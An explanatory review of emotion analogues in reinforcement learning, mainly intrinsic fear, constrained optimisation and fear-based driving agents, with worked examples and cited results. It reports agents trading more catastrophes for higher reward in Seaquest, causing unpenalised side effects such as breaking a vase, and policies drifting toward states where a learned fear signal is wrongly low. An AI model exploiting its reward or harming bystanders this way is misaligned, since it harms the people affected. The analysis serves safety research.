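# Do analogues of fear, regret and empathy make reinforcement learning agents safer?

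## What it means for a learning agent to have something like an emotion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have given agents a part that plays the role of an emotion. A forecast of disaster works like fear, a comparison with the option not taken works like regret, and a weight on how others fare works like empathy. An "emotion analogue" is any such part of an agent's training or decision rule. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything.

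Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers and gave three reasons for the work: emotions might make agents learn faster, help people read a robot's state, and let modellers test theories of emotion on a working learner. Safety was not an original motive, and whether an emotion analogue also keeps an agent from doing something disastrous is a separate question. An agent trained on reward tends to do whatever raises that reward, so an emotion analogue that adds to the reward may give the agent something else to exploit.

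### A robot, a vase and an exit

In an example from *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), a simulated cleaning robot moves about a grid of 64 cells. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each patch of dirt it cleans, −1 for breaking a vase and 1 for reaching the exit. The *state* is the robot's cell together with the list of patches it has cleaned, so with two patches there are 256 states. Each move is an *action*, and the *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A broken vase can stand in for a *catastrophe*, an outcome that a good policy should reach rarely or never.

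The robot's task is to collect the largest possible *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$ is the *discount*. Hilpert and colleagues set it at 0.95, so a robot that earns 0.5 for cleaning a patch now and 1 for leaving by the exit two moves later has a return of $0.5 + 0.95^2 \approx 1.40$. Discounting makes the agent prefer short routes. It also makes the agent give less weight to distant harm, so a vase that breaks fifty moves from now counts for less than 8% of what it would count now.

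To choose well, the agent estimates a *Q-function*. $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Given good estimates the policy is simple: take the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random move to explore. The agent can start with every estimate at zero and correct one of them after each move. The standard correction is the Q-learning update:

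$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent lands in, and the learning rate $\alpha$ (0.1 in the cleaning world) sets the size of the correction. The *temporal difference error* $\delta$ measures how much better or worse things have just turned out than previously estimated.

Suppose the world has only two cells, A and B, side by side, with the exit to the right of B and a vase just above B, and that breaking the vase ends the episode. B is then a *danger state*, one from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. The first time the robot steps from B to the exit, the error is 1 and the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.1. The second time, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. After twenty visits, it is about 0.88. Value also spreads backwards to the step from A to B. That step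 earns no reward itself, but once an action at B has an estimate of 0.1, stepping there produces an error of 0.095 and the step's own estimate starts to rise. With enough visits, the two estimates settle at 1 and 0.95 and the errors vanish.

With the vase, by contrast, the first collision produces an error of −1 and moves the estimate only to −0.1, far from the true value. But −0.1 is already worse than the alternatives, so the robot returns only when a random move sends it there. Hilpert and colleagues saw this pattern in the full grid, where the size of the error, averaged over five moves, faded over 300 episodes almost everywhere except at the vases. They compare the persistent signal to trauma but warn readers not to take the word literally. A plainer reading is that the agent learns to rank the vase last well before it learns how bad the vase is, and that every further correction requires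 breaking another vase.

A table of estimates is enough for 256 states, but a robot with a camera has too many possible states for a table. Practitioners instead use a neural network that takes in a state and outputs values for the actions. This method, called *function approximation*, lets the agent apply what it has learned to states it has never visited. However, all the network's estimates depend on the same weights, so training on one state also changes the values of others, whereas a table entry changes only when the agent revisits that state.

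Most such agents also train from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that drawing moves from the buffer at random keeps the network from fitting too closely to its latest experience. *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (2023) describes the usual design, in which each new move replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 moves and the robot has learned to keep away from vases. After another 10,000 moves without breaking one, the buffer contains no examples of a broken vase. Nothing then keeps the network's estimate low, and if that estimate drifts upwards, the robot will break a vase again. The robot forgets the danger because it has succeeded in avoiding it. The next section covers the intrinsic fear algorithm, which was designed to address this problem.

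### Emotions as prediction errors

According to one influential theory, every agent of this sort already has the basis for emotion. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposed that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal difference error. In this theory, joy is a positive error and distress is a negative one, so the robot would feel joy of size 1 when it first reached the exit and almost none the hundredth time.

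Broekens chose the error over the reward and the learned value mainly because the error fades with repetition, as pleasure in a repeated treat does. The reward at the exit is 1 on every visit, and the learned value rises to a plateau. The error is also the only one of the three that turns negative when an expected treat fails to arrive.

Hope and fear are anticipated errors. To have them, an agent needs a model of its world, an estimate $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of which state follows which action, so that it can simulate possible futures before acting. Fear is a negative error that arises in the simulation. Broekens illustrates this with a six-year-old boy who climbs rocks without fear and his mother, who is frightened while she holds him at the edge of a ravine. The climbing is objectively more dangerous, but only the mother can imagine the fall. A plain Q-learner has no model of its world, so on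 this theory it can have analogues of joy and distress but not of hope or fear.

Suppose the floor at B is slippery, so that a step to the right reaches the exit nine times in ten and hits the vase the tenth time. After long training, that step is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. An agent with a model, standing at B, can simulate both success, which brings an error of +0.2, and a slip, which brings an error of −1.8. Weighted by their chances, the two errors cancel, which is what it means for the estimate to be correct. But the agent can still simulate each outcome, so Broekens holds that hope and fear can persist after learning wherever outcomes stay uncertain. In simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, Broekens's group found a stronger fear signal when the cliff was closer, when the agent simulated more futures, and when it assumed less control over its own actions.

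An earlier version of the theory, in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014), identified hope and fear with the positive and negative parts of a state's value. Broekens later dropped this because a learned value settles at a fixed number, so the agent would go on fearing things to which it was fully accustomed. Some human evidence counts against the present version. *Affect, Learning, and Choice* (Parr, 2026) reports conditioning studies in which the pleasantness of people's experience appeared to follow the value of a stimulus relative to a reference point, not its reinforcing effect. Broekens also acknowledges that the theory does not cover music, humour or mood, and that anger and guilt need an agent that can attribute actions to others.

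The claim about machines concerns function, meaning the part a signal plays in learning and choice. It does not imply that a robot feels distress when it breaks a vase. Broekens says that learning machines simulate emotions, and that a simulated emotion is not a feeling, just as simulated weather is not rain. Hilpert and colleagues likewise say that they are not equating the error with affect.

For safety, it matters more that the theory adds little to the algorithm. "It is not the fear that drives the behavior", Broekens writes; fear manifests an adjustment that the learning process makes anyway. Relabelling $\delta$ as distress does not change how many vases the robot breaks, so a designer who wants different behaviour has to change something in the agent. Adding a model of the world can help, since an agent that simulates the slip may avoid it without experiencing it first, but that benefit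 comes from planning rather than from the label. The relabelled signal may still be useful to an onlooker, and Hilpert and colleagues want to show it to people who teach robots.

### Where an emotion analogue can enter

Moerland and colleagues sorted emotional agents by what the emotion affects: the reward, the state, learning parameters such as $\alpha$, or the choice of action. In a final group, the emotion affects none of these and the robot only displays it. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted safety methods by whether they change the criterion the agent maximises or the way it explores. Leaving out displays and learning parameters, the two schemes together give five places where an emotion analogue could make an agent safer.

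One choice at cell B is enough to tell them apart. The robot can take the slippery step, worth 0.8 on average, or a dry detour, which reaches the exit on the sixth move and is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. An ordinary agent takes the slippery step, which gains it less than 0.03 on average and carries a one-in-ten chance of a broken vase.

Emotion-like signals are most commonly added to the reward. Adding terms to the reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and every emotional change to the reward that Moerland and colleagues found was of this kind. A designer might subtract a fear signal equal to a coefficient $c$ times the predicted chance of breaking the vase. This lowers the reward for the slippery step by $0.1c$, and the robot prefers the detour once $c$ exceeds about 0.26. The agent still maximises expected return, but the return now includes the fear signal.

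A designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change the criterion the robot optimises. If it maximises the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes, the slippery step scores −1 and the detour 0.77, so it takes the detour. This makes the robot risk-averse without an extra penalty for breaking vases.

A third possibility is a *constraint*, a limit on expected harm that the policy must stay within. For example, the robot may pursue any return as long as the chance of a broken vase stays below 5 per cent.

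An override acts later, at the moment of action. A separate rule blocks the slippery step whenever predicted danger passes a threshold, regardless of the step's Q-value. This can be quick and effective, but it may leave the agent's values unchanged. If the slippery step still has the highest Q-value, the robot will take it as soon as someone removes the rule.

Last, an emotion analogue can be part of the agent's internal representation. Some designers write the value as $Q(s,a,e)$, where $e$ is an emotional state that the agent treats as part of its situation. Moerland and colleagues give the example of Maggie, a social robot that learned separate action values for when its fear was active. In a large network, the analogue may be a pattern of internal activity that researchers find or alter. Its effect depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which makes it the hardest of the five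 to predict. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, uses a coarser division between emotions as variables that condition behaviour and as goals that guide learning. Representations belong to the first group and reward terms to the second.

### A price and a limit

A fear term in the reward and a constraint on harm both make the robot avoid the vase, but their effects differ when circumstances change. Suppose the designer has set $c = 0.5$, which is enough to make the robot take the detour, and the exit reward then doubles to 2. The slippery step is now worth 1.7 and the detour about 1.55, so a penalty of 0.05 is too small to make up the difference. The robot goes back to the slippery step, although the fear signal hasn't changed, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

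A constraint states the limit itself. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cumulative cost (here a cost of 1 for each broken vase), and $d$ the limit. The agent should maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve this, which folds the limit into one expression:

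$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \bigl[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr) \,\bigr]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ also penalizes harm, but its value changes during training. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier never changes. When the exit reward doubles, $\lambda$ keeps rising, to about 1.52, until the slippery step is no longer worth taking.

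With a limit of $d = 0.05$, the best policy at B takes the slippery step half the time, which uses up all the broken vases the limit allows. No fixed penalty makes that mixture the single best policy. Below the tipping point of 0.26 the robot always risks the slip, above it the robot never does, and exactly on it the two routes tie. Ramirez and colleagues found something similar when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The adjustable multiplier hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

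In theory, the two are closer than this may suggest. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a result that constrained decision problems have no duality gap, so with unlimited data the adjustable method converges on the best permitted policy. A correct penalty weight therefore exists, but the designer seldom knows it beforehand, and it changes with the rewards. Penalties that apply only above the limit are also hard to set. *CSPO* (2026) notes that they often need large, problem-specific coefficients, which can make an agent overcautious.

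Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that training with constraints can oscillate, and that a limit which holds on the training data may fail on new data, though they add that penalties do no better on new data. If a learned fear signal supplies the cost, the limit applies to the predicted damage rather than to the vases actually broken, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still break vases by going where the prediction is too low.

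### Four meanings of "safer"

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as the attempt to secure reasonable performance or respect safety limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This covers two different measurements, the number of vases the robot breaks while it learns and the number it breaks once training is over. *Safe exploration*, learning by trial without serious harm during the trials, aims to lower the first number, and it matters most when the training happens on real machines among real people. A simulated robot that breaks a thousand vases in training and none afterwards has done badly on the first measurement and perfectly on the second. A robot that trains with an override and then works without one may break few vases in training and many afterwards.

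"Safer" can also mean less harm to others. In the cleaning world, breaking the vase has a reward of −1, so the robot's loss and the owner's loss coincide. If the designer leaves the vase out of the reward, the robot will break it whenever the vase is on the shortest path, and will lose no reward for doing so. Researchers call this a *side effect*. A fear analogue that forecasts the agent's own losses can't prevent it, because the agent has no loss to forecast. This is much of the reason researchers are interested in analogues of empathy.

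Finally, a safe agent may not stay safe. Further training can undo its caution, for example when the replay buffer loses its last example of a broken vase. It can also steer the policy towards states where the fear signal is wrongly low. The agent's caution may also fail to carry over to new situations, such as an exit with a larger penalty, a vase of an unfamiliar shape, or a room with the slippery patch in a different place. An experiment that stops when training ends and tests the robot only in the rooms it trained in does not measure either problem.

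## Fear as a learned forecast of catastrophe

A robot that avoids breaking vases for long enough loses every example of a broken vase from its replay buffer, and may then break one again. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this pattern after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push the same boulder uphill forever. Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, began the line of work in which an agent trains a separate model to forecast disaster and subtracts the forecast from its reward. A 2018 revision added two theorems and experiments on Atari games.

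Intrinsic fear is meant only to ensure that an agent does not keep making the same mistake throughout training. It does not prevent the first catastrophe, or even the first few hundred.

### How a network forgets a disaster

The simplest demonstration is Adventure Seeker, a game in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts between 0.25 and 0.75. A move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who passes 1 falls off the edge and the episode ends. In the solution, the player moves right when below a threshold near the top and left when above it.

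A *deep Q-network* (DQN), the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, quickly finds a nearly optimal threshold. With more training, it alternates between that policy and one that always goes right. The rate of falls settles at a constant as training continues.

Lipton and colleagues trace this to the same loss of examples. Once the policy is safe, its data contain almost no falls. Reward in those data rises steadily with height, and the network can extend that trend to the edge. When it gives moving right the highest value at every position, the agent falls again.

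Some researchers suspected that the problem instead came from a mismatch in Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally even though the agent sometimes acts at random. This mismatch can destabilize a network. Lipton and colleagues therefore repeated the toy experiments with expected SARSA, a variant that estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, but the problem remained.

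The problem also appears in other algorithms. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong with A3C, which learns from fresh experience without a replay buffer. They counted the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, and set the penalty higher than the most reward the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent still kept causing them at a low, steady rate. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

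Saunders and colleagues tested whether random exploration was to blame by counting attempted catastrophes, which an automatic blocker prevented. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode. With the randomness switched off, so that it always took its most probable action, the rate rose to 0.079. With learning switched off instead, the rate fell to 0.003, and with both off it was zero. The problem was continued learning rather than random exploration, and a huge penalty did not fix it.

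A larger replay buffer only delays forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated car four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An agent with a replay buffer of a million steps kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million, when new data had begun to replace the old. An agent trained with PPO, a common algorithm that discards its data after each round of learning, lost the skill as soon as the task changed. In Adventure Seeker, the agent's behaviour changes while the task stays the same, but the buffer loses its old examples in the same way.

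Small networks can also forget what they have learned. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a model with two parameters had to fetch an apple along a line. It lost abilities from its earlier training, and the loss was worse when the apple was further away.

Lipton and colleagues tried methods that keep catastrophes in memory and replay them more often, and report, without figures, that none improved on the plain DQN. A likely reason is that replaying a catastrophe directly corrects only the value of the last step. That correction must then spread back to earlier states through the same network whose estimates keep drifting.

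### The algorithm, step by step

Intrinsic fear puts the memory of disaster in a second network, the *fear model*, which has training data of its own. The fear model takes in a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. The designer doesn't have to describe the danger states in advance, but the agent must be able to recognize a catastrophe once it has happened. Training then repeats four steps:

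1. The agent acts, usually on its Q-values and sometimes at random, and stores each move in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent sorts the states it passed through. The last $k$ of them go on a danger list and the earlier ones on a safe list. The number $k$ is the *fear radius*. If the episode was shorter than $k$ steps, every state goes on the danger list.
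3. After each move, the fear model trains on a small batch of states. Half come from the danger list, with the label 1, and half from the safe list, with the label 0.
4. The Q-network trains on a batch from the replay buffer, with fear subtracted from the target towards which it moves its estimates.

The modified target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - c_t\,F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the state the agent lands in, and $c_t$ is the *fear factor* at step $t$. If $s'$ is itself a catastrophe, the target is simply $r - c_t$. The fear factor starts near zero and rises in a straight line to its full value $c$ over a set number of steps.

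The fear penalty is phased in gradually because an untrained agent fails quickly. In Cart-Pole, a classic task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the first episodes all last fewer than 20 steps. With a fear radius of 20, every state in those episodes goes on the danger list, so fear at full strength would penalize the agent wherever it went.

The equal halves in the third step keep the fear model from forgetting past catastrophes. Suppose an agent has fallen 40 times and the fear radius is 5, so the danger list holds 200 states. After a million safe moves, those states would make up 0.02% of an ordinary random sample. They still fill half of every batch used to train the fear model, and the algorithm never removes them from the list.

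However, balancing the batches also distorts the forecast. Suppose the lists hold 200 danger states and 9,800 safe ones, and one state appears once on the danger list and nine times on the safe list. Catastrophe followed that state one time in ten, but a fear model that fits its balanced batches perfectly will give it a score of 0.84, because it makes up a much larger share of the danger list than of the safe list. If the agent then avoids the state while the safe list grows tenfold, the score rises to 0.98. So the model can greatly exaggerate how dangerous each state is even when it ranks them well.

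### The most that fear can cost

An agent that fears too much may be useless, so the first theorem in the 2018 revision limits how much reward fear can cost. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with every reward between 0 and 1, and let $\eta_F(\pi)$ be the same average after subtracting fear. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the original rewards, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of its time that it spends in danger states. Finally, let $\pi_F$ be the best policy once fear is part of the reward. If the fear model is perfect, then

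$$\eta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi_F) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\pi_F) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*) - c\,\varepsilon$$

The fearful agent therefore loses at most $c\,\varepsilon$ of reward per step. Suppose we subtract the fear penalty from the fearless policy $\pi^*$'s reward. The penalty is at most $c$ in each danger state, and $\pi^*$ is in those states at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, so its average penalized reward is at least $\eta(\pi^*) - c\,\varepsilon$. The policy $\pi_F$ maximizes penalized reward, so its penalized reward is at least as high, and its reward without the penalty is no lower than that.

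If the best policy spends 2% of its time in danger, a fear factor of 0.5 reduces the reward by at most 0.01 per step, which is very little when rewards run up to 1. With a fear factor of 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used in Adventure Seeker, the bound is 0.8. This guarantees little, since the agent could lose most of the available reward and still be within the bound.

If the best policy never enters danger, fear doesn't reduce its return, however strong the fear is. The theorem is therefore most useful when good behaviour keeps the agent far from danger, which is often not the case. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave. This encourages a steeper blade angle, and the best shave is very close to a catastrophic one.

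### Danger at a price

The theorem puts no number on how much danger remains, which is what matters for safety, but the reasoning in its proof yields one. Take any policy $\pi_0$ that never enters a danger state, and let $\varepsilon_F$ be the share of time that the fearful policy $\pi_F$ spends in danger. Since $\pi_F$ is the best policy after paying for fear, it does at least as well as $\pi_0$, which pays nothing:

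$$\eta(\pi_F) - c\,\varepsilon_F \;\ge\; \eta(\pi_0) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \varepsilon_F \;\le\; \frac{\eta(\pi_F) - \eta(\pi_0)}{c}$$

The share of time an agent spends in danger is at most the extra reward per step from taking the risk, divided by the fear factor. If taking the risk adds 0.1 reward per step, a fear factor of 0.5 allows the agent to spend up to 20% of its time in danger, and a fear factor of 40 allows up to 0.25%.

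Comparing $\pi_F$ with $\pi^*$ in the same way shows that, with a perfect fear model, the fearful policy never spends more time in danger than the fearless one. But fear only penalizes danger and does not forbid it. If the reward for taking the risk doubles, the bound allows twice as much danger. Similarly, the cleaning robot went back to the slippery step when the exit became more valuable.

The total penalty for a catastrophe is roughly the fear radius times the fear factor, because the penalty applies in each of the last $k$ states. In Adventure Seeker that comes to 5 × 40 = 200, as much as the player could earn in 200 steps at the top of the hill. In the Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, it comes to about 2.5, so an agent that can gain more than that by losing a life has an incentive to do so.

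### When the fear model is wrong

All of this assumes a perfect fear model. A real one learns from a finite number of states, $N$, and Theorem 2 bounds the average return that the agent loses by relying on it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is of the order of

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_p}\cdot\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{N} \;+\; \frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{1-\gamma_p}$$

Here $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the fear model can fit, and $\gamma_p$ is the discount the agent plans with, which may be lower than the true discount $\gamma$. If the two discounts are equal, the second term vanishes and the first reduces to $c\,(V + \log(1/\delta))/N$. Errors in the fear model then matter in proportion to the fear factor, and they shrink as data accumulate. A lower $\gamma_p$ makes the agent more short-sighted, which limits the damage from false alarms and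 missed ones but also makes the agent ignore real future rewards. By this formula, lowering $\gamma_p$ helps only when $c\,(V + \log(1/\delta))/N$ is greater than 1.

The guarantee needs a great deal of data to become useful. The bound on the fear model's average error, given in the appendix, has a constant of 3,200. The average error can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For a fear model with a VC dimension of 1,000 and 95% confidence, that requires about 3.2 million states.

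A more serious limitation is that the error is an average over the states that the agent visits. The fear model learned from states that the *previous* policy visited, and its next update changes the policy. The appendix therefore adds another term to the bound:

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma_p}\int \bigl|\,\omega_{t+1}(s) - \omega_t(s)\,\bigr|\,ds$$

where $\omega_t(s)$ describes how much of its time the policy after update $t$ spends in state $s$. Suppose an update moves just 1% of the agent's visits to states where it never went before. The integral is then 0.02. With a planning discount of 0.95 and a fear factor of 40, the extra term is 16, which swamps any reward between 0 and 1. With a fear factor of 0.5 it is 0.2.

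Lipton and colleagues expect successive fear models, and so successive policies, to grow more alike during training, which would shrink the term. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, where they found forgetting in every deep learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also cite earlier work on *policy churn*, in which a few updates to a value network change the preferred action for a large share of possible inputs. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the policy shifts abruptly and takes the agent into unfamiliar states, which is also how a forgetful agent comes to repeat its catastrophes.

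### Two toy problems and three video games

In practice the method did better than its guarantees. Lipton and colleagues tested it on toy problems against an otherwise identical DQN without a fear model. The Q-network and the fear model each had a single hidden layer of 128 units. In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 moves, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs and then survived indefinitely, while the plain DQN never stopped falling.

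Cart-Pole was harder. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen, and a plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some fearful agents ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the Q-network received a signal that some states were worse than others while there was still time to act.

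Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20 and phased fear in over a million steps. With the longer radius, some states appear on both lists, and the fear model gives them intermediate scores. The fearful agents then far outperformed the plain ones. The result also shows that performance depends greatly on the radius. The only guide to choosing it is that it should be long enough for the agent to escape and short enough that some states remain safe.

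Neither toy experiment separates the effect of the forecast from the effect of a larger penalty. When the plain DQN falls off the hill, it only stops collecting reward. The fearful agent loses 40 when it falls, in addition to the penalties it receives on the way. A fairer test would give the plain agent the same large penalty for falling but no fear model. The Pong experiment comes close to that test, and its agent's failure suggests that the forecast contributes something, although both the game and the learning algorithm were different.

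Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe in the three Atari games. In Asteroids, where the player must avoid colliding with rocks while shooting them, the fearful agent clearly outperformed the plain DQN. In Freeway, a chicken scores only by getting across a busy road. The plain DQN, exploring at random, never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, but the fearful agent learned to cross. The Freeway result mainly reflects faster learning, because a penalty for being hit gives the agent something to learn from long before its first success.

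Seaquest, in which a submerged player shoots fish and must surface for air, matters most for safety. The fearful agent earned much more reward than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. It appeared to have fewer catastrophes at first, but Lipton and colleagues reported that it later began "exchanging more catastrophes for higher reward", and they thought the interplay deserved more study. The size of the penalty may explain the change. If a lost life counts for about 2.5 in reward, a skilled player gains by risking death whenever the risk brings in more than that. If fear helps the agent become skilled, it also helps it reach the point where taking such risks increases its total reward.

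### A later comparison

Independent tests of intrinsic fear are scarce, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the original experiments. The closest is *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021), which uses intrinsic fear as one of several baselines on six simulated robot tasks. The method it proposes stores actions that once got the robot out of danger and reuses them in similar situations. The paper also tests PPO, both alone and with an adjustable multiplier that enforces a limit on harm.

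The table shows cumulative failures during training. On each task, the algorithm that failed most has a value of 1.00. That algorithm is sometimes not in the table.

| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with multiplier | PPO with multiplier and stored recoveries | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past fixed traps | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box past fixed traps | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
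| Survive among moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

With fixed traps, intrinsic fear had the fewest failures of all the methods. With moving traps, it had 0.70 failures, while the methods that used constraints or stored recoveries had between 0.05 and 0.17. Hsu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A moving trap may make it harder to tell a dangerous state from a safe one several steps ahead. The lists of dangerous and safe states would then largely overlap, and the fear model would have little to learn from. On the three tasks with a robot arm or hand, intrinsic fear beat plain PPO by a wide margin but was never the best method.

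Some of the gap may come from the underlying learning algorithms, because intrinsic fear ran on a DQN, or a related algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, while the competing methods ran on PPO and its relatives. Hsu and colleagues were also promoting their own method, and they averaged their learning curves over only three runs.

When the task was to reach a goal past fixed traps, the agent with the fewest failures also earned the lowest reward. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which mark every state within the fear radius of a failure as dangerous, even those from which the robot could easily have recovered. The agent therefore learns to treat all of these states as though failure were certain. The balanced batches would make this worse, because they raise the score of any state that once came shortly before a failure and that the agent has since learned to avoid.

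## Fear that is taught, anticipated or kept within a limit

Intrinsic fear is hard to use in a car. The agent has to crash many times before its fear model works well, and even then danger only incurs a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward will outweigh. Later designers worked on both problems. To avoid these crashes, some gave the agent a model of the world in which it could simulate them, and others taught it fear from a few recorded examples. Several also replaced the fixed penalty with a limit on how much fear a policy may produce.

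### An adversary in the imagination

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes FNI-RL, a system modelled on the amygdala, a part of the brain that sets off defensive responses to threats. According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the team worked, FNI-RL builds its fear signal from the bad outcomes the car anticipates and from its uncertainty.

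Two policies learn together, as Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe the method. A driver, $\pi$, seeks reward while keeping its cumulative fear under a bound. An adversary, $\nu$, tries to make the same fear as large as possible. If $J$ is the expected return and $J_F$ the expected sum of fear, the two problems are

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\nu)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_F(\pi,\nu)\le F_{\max}, \qquad\quad \max_{\nu}\; J_F(\pi,\nu)$$

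At each step the system combines the two policies' action probabilities and picks an action from the result. The driver therefore has to learn to stay within its bound while the other policy keeps making dangerous actions more likely.

This partly solves the forgetting problem, because the adversary keeps producing examples of danger after the driver has become careful. But the driver's dangerous errors occur in situations where the fear signal is low and the danger is real, and training the adversary to maximize fear does not lead it to those situations.

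He and colleagues trained the car in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The project's code page, TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, lists five tasks: four turns or crossings at junctions without traffic lights, and one long drive through mixed traffic. The car did better than the baseline agents and about as well as 30 certified human drivers. NTU adds that the car beat the human drivers at avoiding a collision when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. Both comparisons with humans involved hazardous scenarios, so they are little evidence of how the car compares with people in ordinary driving.

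Another team later tested FNI-RL on different roads, using traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*). Across 100 scenarios that the agents had not trained on, SAC, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, collided in 21.2% and FNI-RL in 12.4%. When the team made the surrounding cars behave more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly, the figures rose to 43.8% and 29.0%. FNI-RL's average speed was only about 4% lower than SAC's in both cases, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving very slowly.

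That is a reduction of a third or more. It is harder to tell how much of it is due to fear, because FNI-RL also has a world model and an adversary, and the comparison removes all of them at once.

### A limit on average fear, and an expert at the wheel

Hu and colleagues' own system, SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), has a more explicit fear signal. A group of neural networks predicts, for each state and action, the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Fear at time $t$ is a weighted sum

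$$F_t = \beta\,\hat{c}_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted chance of a violation, $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is the networks' uncertainty on a comparable scale, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 30% chance of a crash and an uncertainty of 0.1 give a fear of 0.2. So do a 10% chance and an uncertainty of 0.3. The system also runs its predictions several steps ahead, so that it can react to a danger that takes a moment to develop.

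The uncertainty term, $\hat{\sigma}_t$, is the average of the spreads that the networks predict for the outcome. Hu and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the agent's lack of knowledge, but it ignores disagreement between the networks. Suppose five networks predict that the car ahead will be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres away, each with a spread of 0.1. The average spread is 0.1, so this part of the fear signal stays low, although the disagreement shows that the car's future position is uncertain. Training that rewards low fear could steer a policy towards such situations.

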